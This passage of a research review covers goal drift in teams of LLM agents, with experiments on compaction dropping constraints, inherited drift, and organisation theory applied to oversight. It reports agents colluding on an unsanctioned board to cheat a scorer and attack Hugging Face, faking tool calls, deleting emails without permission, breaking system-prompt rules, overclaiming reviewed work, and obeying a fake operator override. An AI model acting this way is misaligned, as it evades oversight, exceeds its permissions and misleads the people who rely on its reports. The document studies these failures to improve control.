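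The pressure came from news about successful competitors and emails from unhappy investors, none of which contained a direct instruction to change the goal. In other runs, the agent had a temporary goal and had to notice for itself when that goal ended. For example, it might have to make money until the fund reached $5 billion, then return to cutting emissions.

Arike and colleagues calculated two scores, each from 0 to 1. Drift by action is

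b − e

where b is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when left undisturbed, and e is the share in the test. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. (Negative results count as zero.) Subtracting from an undisturbed run removes some plain errors, since an agent that is simply bad at choosing stocks will be bad at it in both runs. Drift by inaction measures how much more of the final portfolio is in the wrong stocks than after an undisturbed run. It catches an agent that buys the right stocks but never sells the old ones.

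All four models drifted in at least some conditions. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, scores for drift by action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agents that profit was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated this drift. Even with this stronger prompt, the agents drifted more after a temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, still followed its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary goal lasting only 16 quarters. Drift by inaction was generally larger than drift by action.

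These models are long out of date, but the tests of why they drifted are still useful. Filling the context with one repeated token, to match the length of the original history, caused little drift in most cases. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense caused more drift as the number of nonsense replies grew. This suggests the models drifted because they copied the pattern of their earlier replies, not just because the instruction was far back in the context, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. If it is right, an agent could also pick up drift by copying another agent's replies.

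### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that they ran both with and without extended reasoning. They used the same simulated fund but scored drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that suit the goal, M is the money in the other stocks, and T is the total budget. The score is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when none does. It describes the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero.

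Under direct pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift in 30 quarters, while GPT-4o-mini drifted from profit towards lower emissions. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of one such GPT-4o-mini run to continue for ten quarters. Their instructions in the system prompt were still to maximise profit. Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning continued the drift and generally made it worse. Gemini and Sonnet with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently went back to maximising profit.

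Drift was worse after a longer history. In another test, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 quarters cutting emissions as a temporary goal, then ten more in which it should have pursued profit. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others named the correct goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the old low-emission stocks, so an agent could have stated the right goal while much of its money still served the wrong one. By contrast, Arike and colleagues had found that what the older models said about their goals matched their drift scores.

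Menon and colleagues also had agents manage the queue in a simulated emergency room, where the stated goal was to put insured patients first whatever their condition. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. In this test, drift meant treating the sickest patients first. An agent can therefore drift toward a goal that is no worse than its original one but that the people in charge did not choose.

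The first takeover test used a single drifted history, and none of these models is current. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme test of four newer models. The models took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when researchers told them to continue another agent's unsafe work.

Whether a handoff passes on drift depends largely on what the new agent receives. The successor agents in Menon's study inherited a full history with dozens of examples to copy. The same could happen when a harness switches models mid-session. A fresh agent that receives the goal statement and the current files has far less old behaviour to imitate. A shared record falls in between. Readers of DeLM's log can at least check the evidence behind each entry, but a record full of past decisions could work more like the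 trading history, with each entry making the next similar decision look normal.

### A new aim from a shared board

The agents that faked tool calls on a hacking test were part of a real case in which an aim that no person had set spread through a shared record. OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to help the group find a way to cheat the automated scorer. This project grew into an attack on the company Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their tasks.

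Many of these agents had received impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board. The board turned many separate attempts into one project, and some agents put that project ahead of their original task.

Drift can also spread without anyone proposing a new aim. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "shared-understanding drift", in which agents keep adapting to one another's reading of a task until their shared understanding no longer matches what the person meant. No single error starts this drift. On the pharmacy project, one worker might record that customers see the warning "during checkout". A second might then design the checkout page around that description, and a third might write a test that accepts a warning after payment. The result would not meet the goal statement, even though each worker's step was consistent with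 the record.

### Which constraints give way under pressure

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift in ordinary programming. An agent handled 12 requests in a row under a rule in its system prompt, working in code that sometimes contained comments opposing the rule. The rules covered three conflicts: usefulness of data against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security. The researchers tested each conflict in both directions, with and without the comments, and ran each version ten times per model.

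GPT-5 mini drifted most. One rule was to save time by not rechecking a user's authorisation before sensitive operations. The model obeyed this rule at first, but when comments appealed to security, it was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. It also obeyed a rule to export user records without anonymising them until comments raised privacy concerns, and then broke the rule almost every time. Haiku 4.5 broke rules in some tests when comments appealed to privacy or security, but rarely did so otherwise.

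Rules usually gave way when they conflicted with values the model already held strongly. Similarly, Arike and colleagues had found that messages appealing to a model's helpfulness caused more drift than blunt demands. But Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way on privacy. Comments about the usefulness of the data led it to export personal records that its rule required it to anonymise.

Some violations were probably errors, though counting broken rules would have classed them all as drift. GPT-5 mini and Grok also broke the convenience rule when no comments opposed it, but a second model that checked whether violations were deliberate did not confirm that these were.

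All three were small or fast models from 2025, and the rules were somewhat artificial. If the pattern holds, agents are more likely to keep following the pharmacy's allergy warning than its budget, because a model's training probably supports the warning and has little bearing on the budget. The source of the pressure also matters, because any worker in a team can leave a comment in the code that every later worker on that file will read.

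### What summaries leave out

In the fund and programming experiments, the agent departed from a goal that was still in its system prompt. Compaction can remove the text of an instruction altogether, especially if a user gave the instruction during the work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured this in agents rebuilding existing programs. The first message told the agents not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. The request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints, but the first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule was unlikely to return.

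Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Compacting more often did not measurably change the task scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, so a developer who looked only at scores would not have noticed the missing rules. The omissions also did not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

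Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real programming sessions containing 269 instructions from users. Summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost only 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build by reading its own files. It can see the pharmacy's compressed images, for example, but nothing in the code shows that the manager said not to touch the payment system.

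Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report that far fewer constraints survived, only 17%. They mostly tested smaller models, and in two of their three settings the history was made by joining separate conversations, so 81% is probably closer to everyday programming. In their email experiment, an agent was instructed to suggest messages for deletion but not to delete any until told to. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

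*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on rules such as sending email only within the company. No model broke a rule that was visible in full. The violation rate was 30% after one compaction and 78% after four. When the agent had never received the rule, the rate was 47%. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points but of general safety norms by only 6, because models often follow those norms without being told. As in the programming tests, constraints held best when the model's training already supported them.

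Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the second model broke a company rule in 15 trials of each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke few rules when it worked from its own summaries, but about half when it worked from summaries by the other two models. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure, although the first row shows that the acting model matters too. In a team, one agent can therefore cause another to depart from the goal without breaking any rule itself, much as a planner can when it weakens a constraint in a handoff.

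Long-term memory has the same weakness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when systems condensed their memories, they kept claims but dropped limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. It also suggests that constraints are lost through rewriting rather than shortening, because agents solved as many programming tasks with placeholders in place of old observations as they did with summaries. That comparison is weak evidence about constraints, because both methods kept the original task in the context, as Salle and colleagues point out. The important factor is whether the original wording remains. In Chen's tests, cutting the oldest messages led to more violations than summarising did, while a method that kept the first message led to none.

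### Where the remedies keep the goal

The simplest remedy is to restate the constraint in the conversation. In the email experiment, repeating it straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. But the person has to remember to do this, and the next compaction can remove the repeated constraint too.

Pinning keeps the original text in the harness, which puts it back into the context after every compaction. Chen's version reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any constraints to a separate list. The list kept over 90% of the constraints, and models that received it followed them in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice tests. Codex similarly stores the objective in a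 database. But Chen's method needs a rule that the harness can quote, so it cannot protect a constraint that nobody has stated.

An agent also has to follow legitimate changes to a pinned goal. Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal partway through a run, without announcing the change. Qwen3 and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, so having the current goal in the context was not enough to make them follow it. Sonnet with reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched. A harness can reduce the risk that an agent keeps pursuing the old goal by telling it that the goal has changed, as Codex does.

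Conversely, an agent may accept a revision from someone with no right to make it. In Chen's tests, a fake operator message cancelling the pinned rule led to violations in 17% of cases. Adding a label saying that conversation could not override the rule reduced this only to 10%. A model that receives both the rule and its supposed cancellation as text cannot reliably identify who wrote them. Chen therefore recommends a separate, trusted channel for changes, which would keep authority over the goal outside the text that agents read.

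Restarting an agent with a clean context, as Cursor does periodically, removes the old behaviour it might copy. The new agent depends on the documents it receives. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a system for engineering simulations in which each agent passes on only a document in a fixed format, not its message history. An engineer approves both the problem specification and the plan, but the agent that runs the simulation receives only the plan. Giving it the specification too would let it check the plan for omissions without bringing back the old history.

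The remaining option is to have an observer outside the working agents keep the original goal and compare their work with it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents may not follow a plan, and that a check at the end may find drift only after much of the work is done. It proposes a separate steering agent, trained by reinforcement learning to detect and correct drift during the run. The steering agent's task is difficult because drift can build up through steps that each look reasonable.

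Such an observer needs the original goal statement, because if it relied on a summary, it could miss the same constraint as the worker. It should also check what the agents have done, because several of Menon's models stated the right goal while holding the wrong stocks. On the pharmacy project, the harness could start a fresh agent every few hours, give it the manager's original text, and have it repeat the test purchases on the current site.

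## What does the study of human organisations say about who should hold a goal?

A pharmacy staffed entirely by people would also need someone to compare the new site with what the manager asked for. Employees forget constraints, pass on incomplete instructions and come to care more about their department's target than about its purpose. Economists, sociologists and armies were working on these problems long before anyone built AI agents. Their answers depend on what each person knows and wants. Language models are fairly similar to employees in having limited knowledge, but assumptions about what employees want apply to them much less well.

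### Chains of means and ends

Simon (1997), in *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, describes purposeful behaviour as a chain. A man moves his legs to reach a letter box, goes there to post a letter, and posts the letter to tell somebody something. In an organisation, different people hold different links of the chain. One worker on the pharmacy's site compresses an image to make a page smaller. The planner wants a smaller page so that it loads in 2 seconds, and the manager wants that because customers give up on slow pages. The worker can compress the image without knowing the manager's reasons, but needs to know them if the easiest way to shrink the page is to remove the allergy warning.

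Simon argues for central decisions with the example of ten people building a boat. If they each follow their own design, the boat will probably leak, and they would do better to agree on a mediocre design and all follow it. Cursor's three planners had the same problem, each with its own SQL package. Simon's example shows why a group needs a single plan, but not why only one member should know the plan's purpose.

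People at the top of an organisation affect the result only by influencing those who do the work. A gunner fires the machine gun, but a major decides where the gunner will stand and what to aim at. Simon distinguishes imposing a decision on an employee from instilling habits and loyalties that lead the employee to make the right decision unprompted. With agents, a planner imposes decisions through its instructions, while habits and loyalties form mostly in training, before the pharmacy's manager is involved.

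The chain is rarely complete. Simon's example is a recreation department that is supposed to improve children's health, fill their leisure time and prevent delinquency. Its administrator may never weigh these aims against one another, but the department's programme determines their relative weight in practice. If most of the programme is athletics for teenage boys, then that is the aim with the greatest weight, whatever the administrator believes. Similarly, in Menon and colleagues' simulated fund, the portfolio was a better guide to an agent's goal than the agent's statements were.

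Dividing a goal still has large benefits. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) retells Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch in a single sequence and has to start again after any interruption. The other builds stable units of ten parts and then joins them. If an interruption is 1% likely at each part, the chance of fitting 1,000 parts without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, while the chance of completing a ten-part unit is about 90%. In Simon's calculation, the second watchmaker works roughly 4,000 times as fast. Agents that lose their context between sessions also need stable units, and Carlini's passing tests served as those units.

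In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon argued that nobody can attend to a whole complex goal, so organisations break it into subgoals and give one to each unit. The members of a unit then come to treat its subgoal as the aim, instead of the whole goal. They notice what bears on it, talk mainly to colleagues who share it, and receive information that others have already selected for its relevance to their job. Management researchers still study the book's ideas, according to *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*, by Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues.

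This last mechanism can work even on an agent with no team spirit. The cost analyst in Shen and colleagues' consultancy saw little besides costs. If the information a unit receives causes the narrowing, changing that information should help more than asking the unit to care about the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues' results with a shared safety document partly fit this prediction.

### An organisation without a single goal

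Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that only individuals have goals, not groups. A firm is a coalition of managers, employees, shareholders and others who want different things, and what outsiders call its goal is the current bargain among them. For example, sales managers want to satisfy every customer's special request, while production managers want long, steady runs. The firm seldom resolves this conflict. It attends to one aim at a time, pleasing customers for a while and then smoothing production, and its spare resources let it tolerate the inconsistencies.

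The pharmacy's goal statement could easily be such a bargain. Marketing may have asked for the 2-second limit, finance for the budget and the head pharmacist for the allergy warning. If the warning alone takes 2.1 seconds, a planner can't work out from the text which department should give way, because the departments never agreed on that. The planner can choose, but it would be settling their dispute without their authority. Paliskara and colleagues' release team did far better once it had the manager's order of priority, which is the part of the bargain that goal statements most often omit.

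Attending to aims one at a time would work badly for agents here. A shop can disappoint some customers one month and make up for it the next, but it can't suspend an allergy warning for a month. Agents may also fail to return to their original goal after pursuing a temporary one, as Arike and colleagues found.

### What a central planner cannot know

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) makes the classic case against central planning of national economies. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to leave half empty. Nobody can send this knowledge to a central board as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details that a decision may depend on. Hayek concludes that the board must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

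A worker's summary has the defect Hayek saw in statistics: it lumps together cases whose differences may matter to a decision. An average load time of 1.9 seconds combines pages that show the warning promptly with pages that show it after payment. The planner could ask for more detail, but it would first need to know that the timing of the warning varied.

Hayek saw that the man on the spot also needs information from elsewhere, and he thought prices supplied it efficiently. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users use less, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A harness could similarly charge each worker for every millisecond its part of the page takes to load, and raise the charge when the allergy lookup needs longer. The workers handling images and reviews would then reduce their load time without having to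 learn why.

This works for quantities that workers can trade against one another. They should not be able to trade away the warning, because no saving in milliseconds would justify dropping it. Part of Hayek's argument also doesn't apply to the pharmacy. He was concerned with people whose own ends matter and who alone know how much they matter, whereas the pharmacy's agents serve the manager's ends. The agents' local knowledge is a reason to let them choose how to serve those ends.

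Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, points out that employees usually move between departments because they are told to, not because a price has changed. He argues that firms exist, even though prices can also coordinate work, because using markets has costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and they can't specify far in advance what they will want. An employment contract avoids these problems by stating only the limits within which the employee will follow directions, so the employer can fill in the details later.

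Among AI agents, Smith's Contract Net resembles Coase's market and suits work that an agent can specify beforehand, while a planner that keeps redirecting its workers is closer to Coase's employer. The limits in the employment contract matter as much as the employer's directions, because without them the employer could order anything. Claude Code applies a limit of this kind, since its classifier does not treat a script's instruction to a worker as a request from the user.

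Coase also explains why one firm does not absorb the whole economy. As a firm grows, organising one more transaction tends to cost more, and the person in charge makes more mistakes in allocating resources. The firm stops growing when organising the next transaction itself would cost as much as leaving it to the market or another firm. A planner reaches a similar limit when it has so many reports to read that it loses track of the goal. Coase expected the limit to come sooner when the work is varied and conditions change often, so a planner could probably supervise 100 workers compressing images more easily than ten workers redesigning different parts of a shop.

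### Calculating who should decide

Economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied teams whose members all want the same outcome but know different things. Their theory of teams provides a way to calculate which division of information and decisions gives the best result on average.

Imagine that the right action for one page of the pharmacy's site is

g + s

where g is what the goal requires and s is an adjustment for conditions on that page. Only the planner knows g, and only the worker knows s, which averages zero and has a variance of 1. If someone chooses action a, the loss is the square of the error:

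(a − g − s)²

A planner that decides alone knows g exactly but can do no better than assume s is zero, so it chooses a = g. Its expected loss is the variance of s, which is 1. If the worker decides instead, it knows s exactly but has only a copy of g, whose error has a variance of 0.5. It treats the copy as exact, so its expected loss is just the variance of the copy's error, 0.5. The worker should therefore decide, even though it understands the goal imperfectly.

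More generally, if each side knows its own part exactly, the worker should decide when

the expected squared error in the worker's copy of g < the expected squared error in the planner's picture of s

Anything that improves communication in either direction can change the answer, as these variations show.

| Who decides | Source of the remaining error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, without a report | Knows nothing about s | 1.0 |
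| Planner, with a good report from the worker | Report leaves an error in s with variance 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Worker, one handoff from the planner | Copy of g has an error with variance 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worker, three handoffs from the planner | Each handoff adds an independent error of 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Worker, with the original goal statement | Misreads g with an error of variance 0.1 | 0.1 |

With two handoffs, the worker and a planner without a report have equal losses, and with three the planner has the smaller loss. But sending the worker the original text may be easier than improving every report or moving the decision. Communication also uses tokens and time, which a designer should add to the losses before comparing them.

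The formula gives small errors little weight and counts errors in either direction equally. That is reasonable for image quality, where a slightly wrong setting does little harm, but not for the allergy warning, which the site either shows in time or doesn't. A copy of the goal could have a low average error and still lack the sentence about the warning. For such constraints, the chance of losing the constraint entirely is a better measure than the variance.

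### The right to decide and real control

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drop team theory's assumption that everyone wants the same thing. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but the board often approves whatever the executives propose. The executives, in turn, may approve whatever their divisions propose. At each level, the better-informed party has the real authority.

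In their model, a principal and a subordinate look for a project. The principal learns which projects are good with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, while the subordinate's favourite is worth only αB on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. If the principal has formal authority and knows the options, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice would probably be worse. Before subtracting the cost of finding out, she can expect

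EB + (1 − E)eαB

If she gives the right to decide to the subordinate, she can expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB

Suppose a planner understands the details of a decision 20% of the time, its worker does so 90% of the time, and α is 0.7. The planner's expected value is 0.704B if it keeps the right to decide and 0.65B if it gives that right to the worker. The difference is small because the planner's right to overrule matters only when both understand the details, which happens in 18% of cases. In 72% of cases, only the worker understands them, so its proposal is adopted regardless of who has the formal right.

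The planner that accepts a load time of 1.9 seconds without learning when the warning appears is in this position, so the worker has real authority over the allergy warning, although nobody decided that it should. In Aghion and Tirole's examples, interests differ because a subordinate wants perks, an easier job or a better career. The pharmacy's worker has none of these motives, but its α may still be low because it received only the speed target.

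Aghion and Tirole's main reason for delegating is that people investigate less when a superior is likely to overrule them. It isn't clear that language models do the same. If they don't, the formulas imply that the planner should keep the formal right, because being able to overrule can only help it when E and e are fixed. The case for delegation would then depend on saving the planner's time and attention. Those savings can be large, because the planner has less time to understand each decision when it has more workers or when decisions are urgent.

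A footnote in the paper suggests a partial remedy. When some options would do real harm, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate proves that it isn't one of them. This requires what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the principal can verify, rather than soft information, which she can only take as a suggestion. For example, a worker's statement that the warning still works is soft information, so the planner can insist on the log of a test purchase that the harness ran, which is hard information, without understanding how the page works.

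They also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop the project later at some cost. That would work well for compressing images, which a planner can undo in a minute, but poorly for the warning, because a customer may buy the wrong medicine before anyone steps in.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that formal authority stays at the top even if a boss promises to delegate, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Software can make that promise harder to break. If the harness lets only the safety lead edit the files that produce the warning, the planner cannot overrule the lead. Formal authority then rests with whoever can change the harness's permissions.

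### Rules that become ends

A manager who cannot watch every decision may rely on rules instead. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explains how the rules can then replace the purpose they were meant to serve. A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave reliably, so it encourages devotion to the rules. To be safe, it encourages more devotion than the work requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. Officials begin to value the rules for their own sake. When an unforeseen case arises, they apply the rules anyway, even though doing so defeats the rules' purpose.

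Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. US officials held that he had not met the requirement because he had gone to Antarctica, although he had travelled under the American flag as a valued member of an American expedition.

Agents can end up in similar situations for different reasons. Merton attributes devotion to the rules to pensions, promotion by seniority and pride in one's craft, none of which an agent has. When a harness ended sessions because progress markers were missing, ordinary code was applying a rule that its designers had not thought through. Merton's essay also discusses trained incapacity, an idea from the economist Thorstein Veblen that applies better to agents. It occurs when a skill that worked in the past produces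 the wrong response in new conditions. The agent that collected a useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grid may be an example.

Armies have tried to tell subordinates the purpose of an order as well as the order itself. In US Army doctrine, a commander's intent is a short statement of why the operation is taking place and what the situation should be when it ends. Subordinates use it to act without new orders when the plan no longer fits the facts. A company sent to capture a bridge may find that the enemy has blown it up. It will know to look for a ford only if it has been told that a relief column must cross the river by morning.

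A planner could write its briefs in the same way. When it tells a worker to cut the allergy lookup from 900 to 300 milliseconds, it could add "so that the page loads within 2 seconds and customers still see any warning before they can buy". If the obvious method fails, the worker can look for another way to achieve that. It also has a reason not to move the warning to the end of the page, which would meet the 300-millisecond target but defeat its purpose.

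Intent leaves a subordinate room for interpretation, which a worker could use badly. It might reason that few customers buy within a second, so a late warning serves the purpose well enough. Military orders therefore also set fixed limits, such as areas where a unit may not fire. Sun and colleagues' experiments with handoffs support explicitly marking such limits as compulsory.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) proposes a similar division for organisations made of agents. People alone would control the mission and values, the system could propose standards for people to approve, and agents would be free to adjust how they coordinate. In its experiments, a design with almost complete autonomy had the lowest quality score, 0.503, while agents working in sequence with bounded autonomy scored 0.724 in a pilot. These scores measure the quality of the work, not whether human control of the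 mission kept the agents true to it.

### Where agents differ from employees

Waites applies March and Simon's ideas directly to a writing system built from AI agents. A reviewer in a firm may look at documents they were told not to read, but an agent can't read a file it has no access to, whatever its instructions or motives. In Waites's system, one agent drafts a text, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. Over 474 tasks, the second agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69% of its projects, and those took an average of 4.3 rounds of revision. One task could be done only by inventing material. Over five rounds, the drafts went from trying to invent it to refusing the task and suggesting alternatives.

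Waites presents these as observations of a working system, without a comparison group, so they can't show that restricting access caused the improvement. The 52% figure is one agent's judgment of another's work, and all the agents used models from the same family, Claude 4.5. The system also drafted the paper, under close human direction.

Using one family of models matters because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Ten human reviewers have had different educations and careers, so their errors partly cancel out. If n reviewers each estimate what the goal requires with an error of variance v, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error in their average has a variance of

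v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With v at 0.5 and independent errors, ten reviewers reduce the variance to 0.05. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.41, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 0.4. The 0.8 is invented, but the example shows why ten copies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Giving reviewers different information, as Waites does, is one way to make their errors less alike.

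The same correlation can help agents work together. If two workers hold copies of g with independent errors of variance 0.5, the difference between their copies has a variance of 1, and their parts of the site may not fit together. If both copies contain the same error, the difference is zero, and the parts will fit even though both workers have misread the goal, as when Simon's ten people follow a mediocre design. Copies of one model may therefore work well together but be poor at catching each other's errors.

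Agents also have no careers, so they lack many of the usual reasons for hiding information from a superior or defending a department's budget. Training may give them other inclinations, such as overclaiming, and threats of dismissal or hopes of promotion would be ill-suited to correcting those. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) observes that earlier research on organisations of software agents could leave out how the agents respond to authority. With language models, that response is something to measure. The paper's experiment compares flat and hierarchical teams with the same roles and communication links.

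Agents also differ from people in how much they can read. No manager can read everything that 100 employees wrote this week, but an agent can read a short shared log like DeLM's in full. This weakens Hayek's argument, but only for facts that somebody has written down. A long enough record will still exceed any context window, and Waites treats this limit as directly analogous to March and Simon's limits on human attention.

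Simon gives three reasons for having some people make decisions for others: coordination, expertise and holding people responsible. Expertise is the weakest reason when the agents are copies of one model. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* points out that an agent can switch freely from architect to analyst, and calls fixed roles a human limitation that designers have needlessly copied. But *OrgAgent* (2026) found that a company-style hierarchy generally did better than both a flat team and a single agent, often with fewer tokens. How much a structure helps may depend on the model. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) simulated a software company with 11 worker roles and found that stronger models spread the work across the roles much as an expert would expect, while weaker ones overused some roles and neglected others.

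A role can also mark who is responsible for something, which is a reason to have roles even if every agent has the same skills. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead was as able as the other coders, but had a duty and the power to carry it out. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds this into a formal definition of an agent organisation. Each role is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed, and when the software loads the organisation, it checks that at most one role is accountable. This prevents two agents from each leaving the final decision to the other, but it also allows an organisation with no accountable role.

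## Can people see, correct and answer for what the system is pursuing?

Making one role accountable achieves little if the person in that role cannot find out what the agents are doing or change it. On the pharmacy project, the manager would have to notice that the site no longer warns customers in time, get a correction to every agent whose work it affects, and explain afterwards how the mistake happened. The system's design affects how hard each of these tasks is.

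### What a person can read

With a central planner, a person can read the plan and the planner's instructions in one place, but these give the planner's account of the job. Yan and colleagues built InconLens around the planner's messages to help developers who run the same task several times find out why some runs fail. The tool splits the messages wherever their meaning shifts sharply, and a language model then proposes milestones, such as finding an exchange rate. The developer corrects the list, compares the runs at each milestone, and can open the workers' actions and the full logs.

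In a case study, an expert who had helped set the requirements for InconLens used it on five runs in which Magentic-One tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. None of the runs finished, and the milestones showed that they had failed at different points. The workers' actions showed that in some runs they kept repeating the same web searches, while in more successful ones they wrote a program to fetch the prices. The planner's messages helped the expert see where to look for the cause of the repetition, but only the raw log showed that websites had blocked the browsing agent with a test that only people are supposed to pass. Five other developers tried InconLens on the same case and liked it, though Yan and colleagues did not measure whether it made them faster or more accurate than ordinary logs would.

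A shared record gives the reader firsthand accounts of the work, because the agents doing it write the entries and can attach evidence. But it doesn't include a single account of where the job stands. Yan and colleagues suggest treating the entries as a "virtual orchestrator" and grouping them by time and meaning to reconstruct the milestones. In a distributed design, a person would have to read every agent's notes and messages, so Yan and colleagues suggest that each agent report what it knows and intends in a standard format. They haven't tested either idea.

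Both ideas would produce more summaries of what agents report, but Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claim to have reviewed files they never opened. Any design also needs to give a manager a view that the harness compiles from the agents' actions, such as which files they changed, which commands they ran and how the tests came out.

### One correction in three designs

Suppose the goal statement requires the site to show the allergy warning before a customer can pay. On the third day, the head pharmacist realises that customers with a full basket may click past a warning shown that late. She and the manager decide that the warning must appear before a customer can add the medicine to the basket. By then ten workers are active, and one is rebuilding the basket page under the old rule.

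If the system has a central planner, the manager gives it the new rule. When only one worker acts at a time, as in Magentic-One, the planner can apply the rule in its next instruction. When all ten work in parallel, the planner may be waiting for their reports, and the harness has to interrupt it. The planner then decides which workers to tell. It will probably tell the one working on the basket page, but it could overlook the one that stores finished product pages, which contain the "add to basket" button. To be sure the rule reaches every worker that needs it, the manager would have to check the planner's new instructions to all ten or have the harness attach the rule to each instruction.

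The planner also has to revise its plan, and He and colleagues measured how well language models do this. They took 200 correct plans, damaged them in known ways, and gave a model feedback in ordinary language on how to repair them. For plans that solve mathematical problems, they also checked whether the repaired plan led to the right answer:

| How the model revised the plan | All repairs | Adding a missing step |
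|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Rewrote one part and saw only that part | 54.5% | 12.8% |
| Rewrote one part and saw the whole plan | 65.7% | 37.8% |
| Wrote a list of edits to the plan | 55.3% | 26.8% |

The pharmacist's correction probably requires adding a step, a new test of the basket page, so the planner should rewrite the whole plan. But a full rewrite can also change steps that nobody asked to change. For the worst type of repair, this happened to 2.7% of the other steps. So the manager should compare the old and new plans, particularly the steps that protect the warning.

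People may not keep up such checks for long. He and colleagues also asked 13 people at an industrial research laboratory to repair faulty plans in sessions of 70 to 171 minutes. Ten of them usually inspected a plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their repairs. As they gained experience, they trusted the tool's automatic edits more. They also grew tired, and late in the session they accepted plausible results without checking them. The group was small, and this finding comes partly from the researchers' notes. But all 13 used language models at least daily, and their average rating of how carefully they verified the output was well above the middle of the scale.

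With a shared record, each agent learns of the change when it next reads the goal document. Suppose agents read it at the start of each task, and a task takes three hours. If T is the time between readings and n agents start at random times, the average agent waits T/2, but the last one can expect to wait

T × n/(n + 1)

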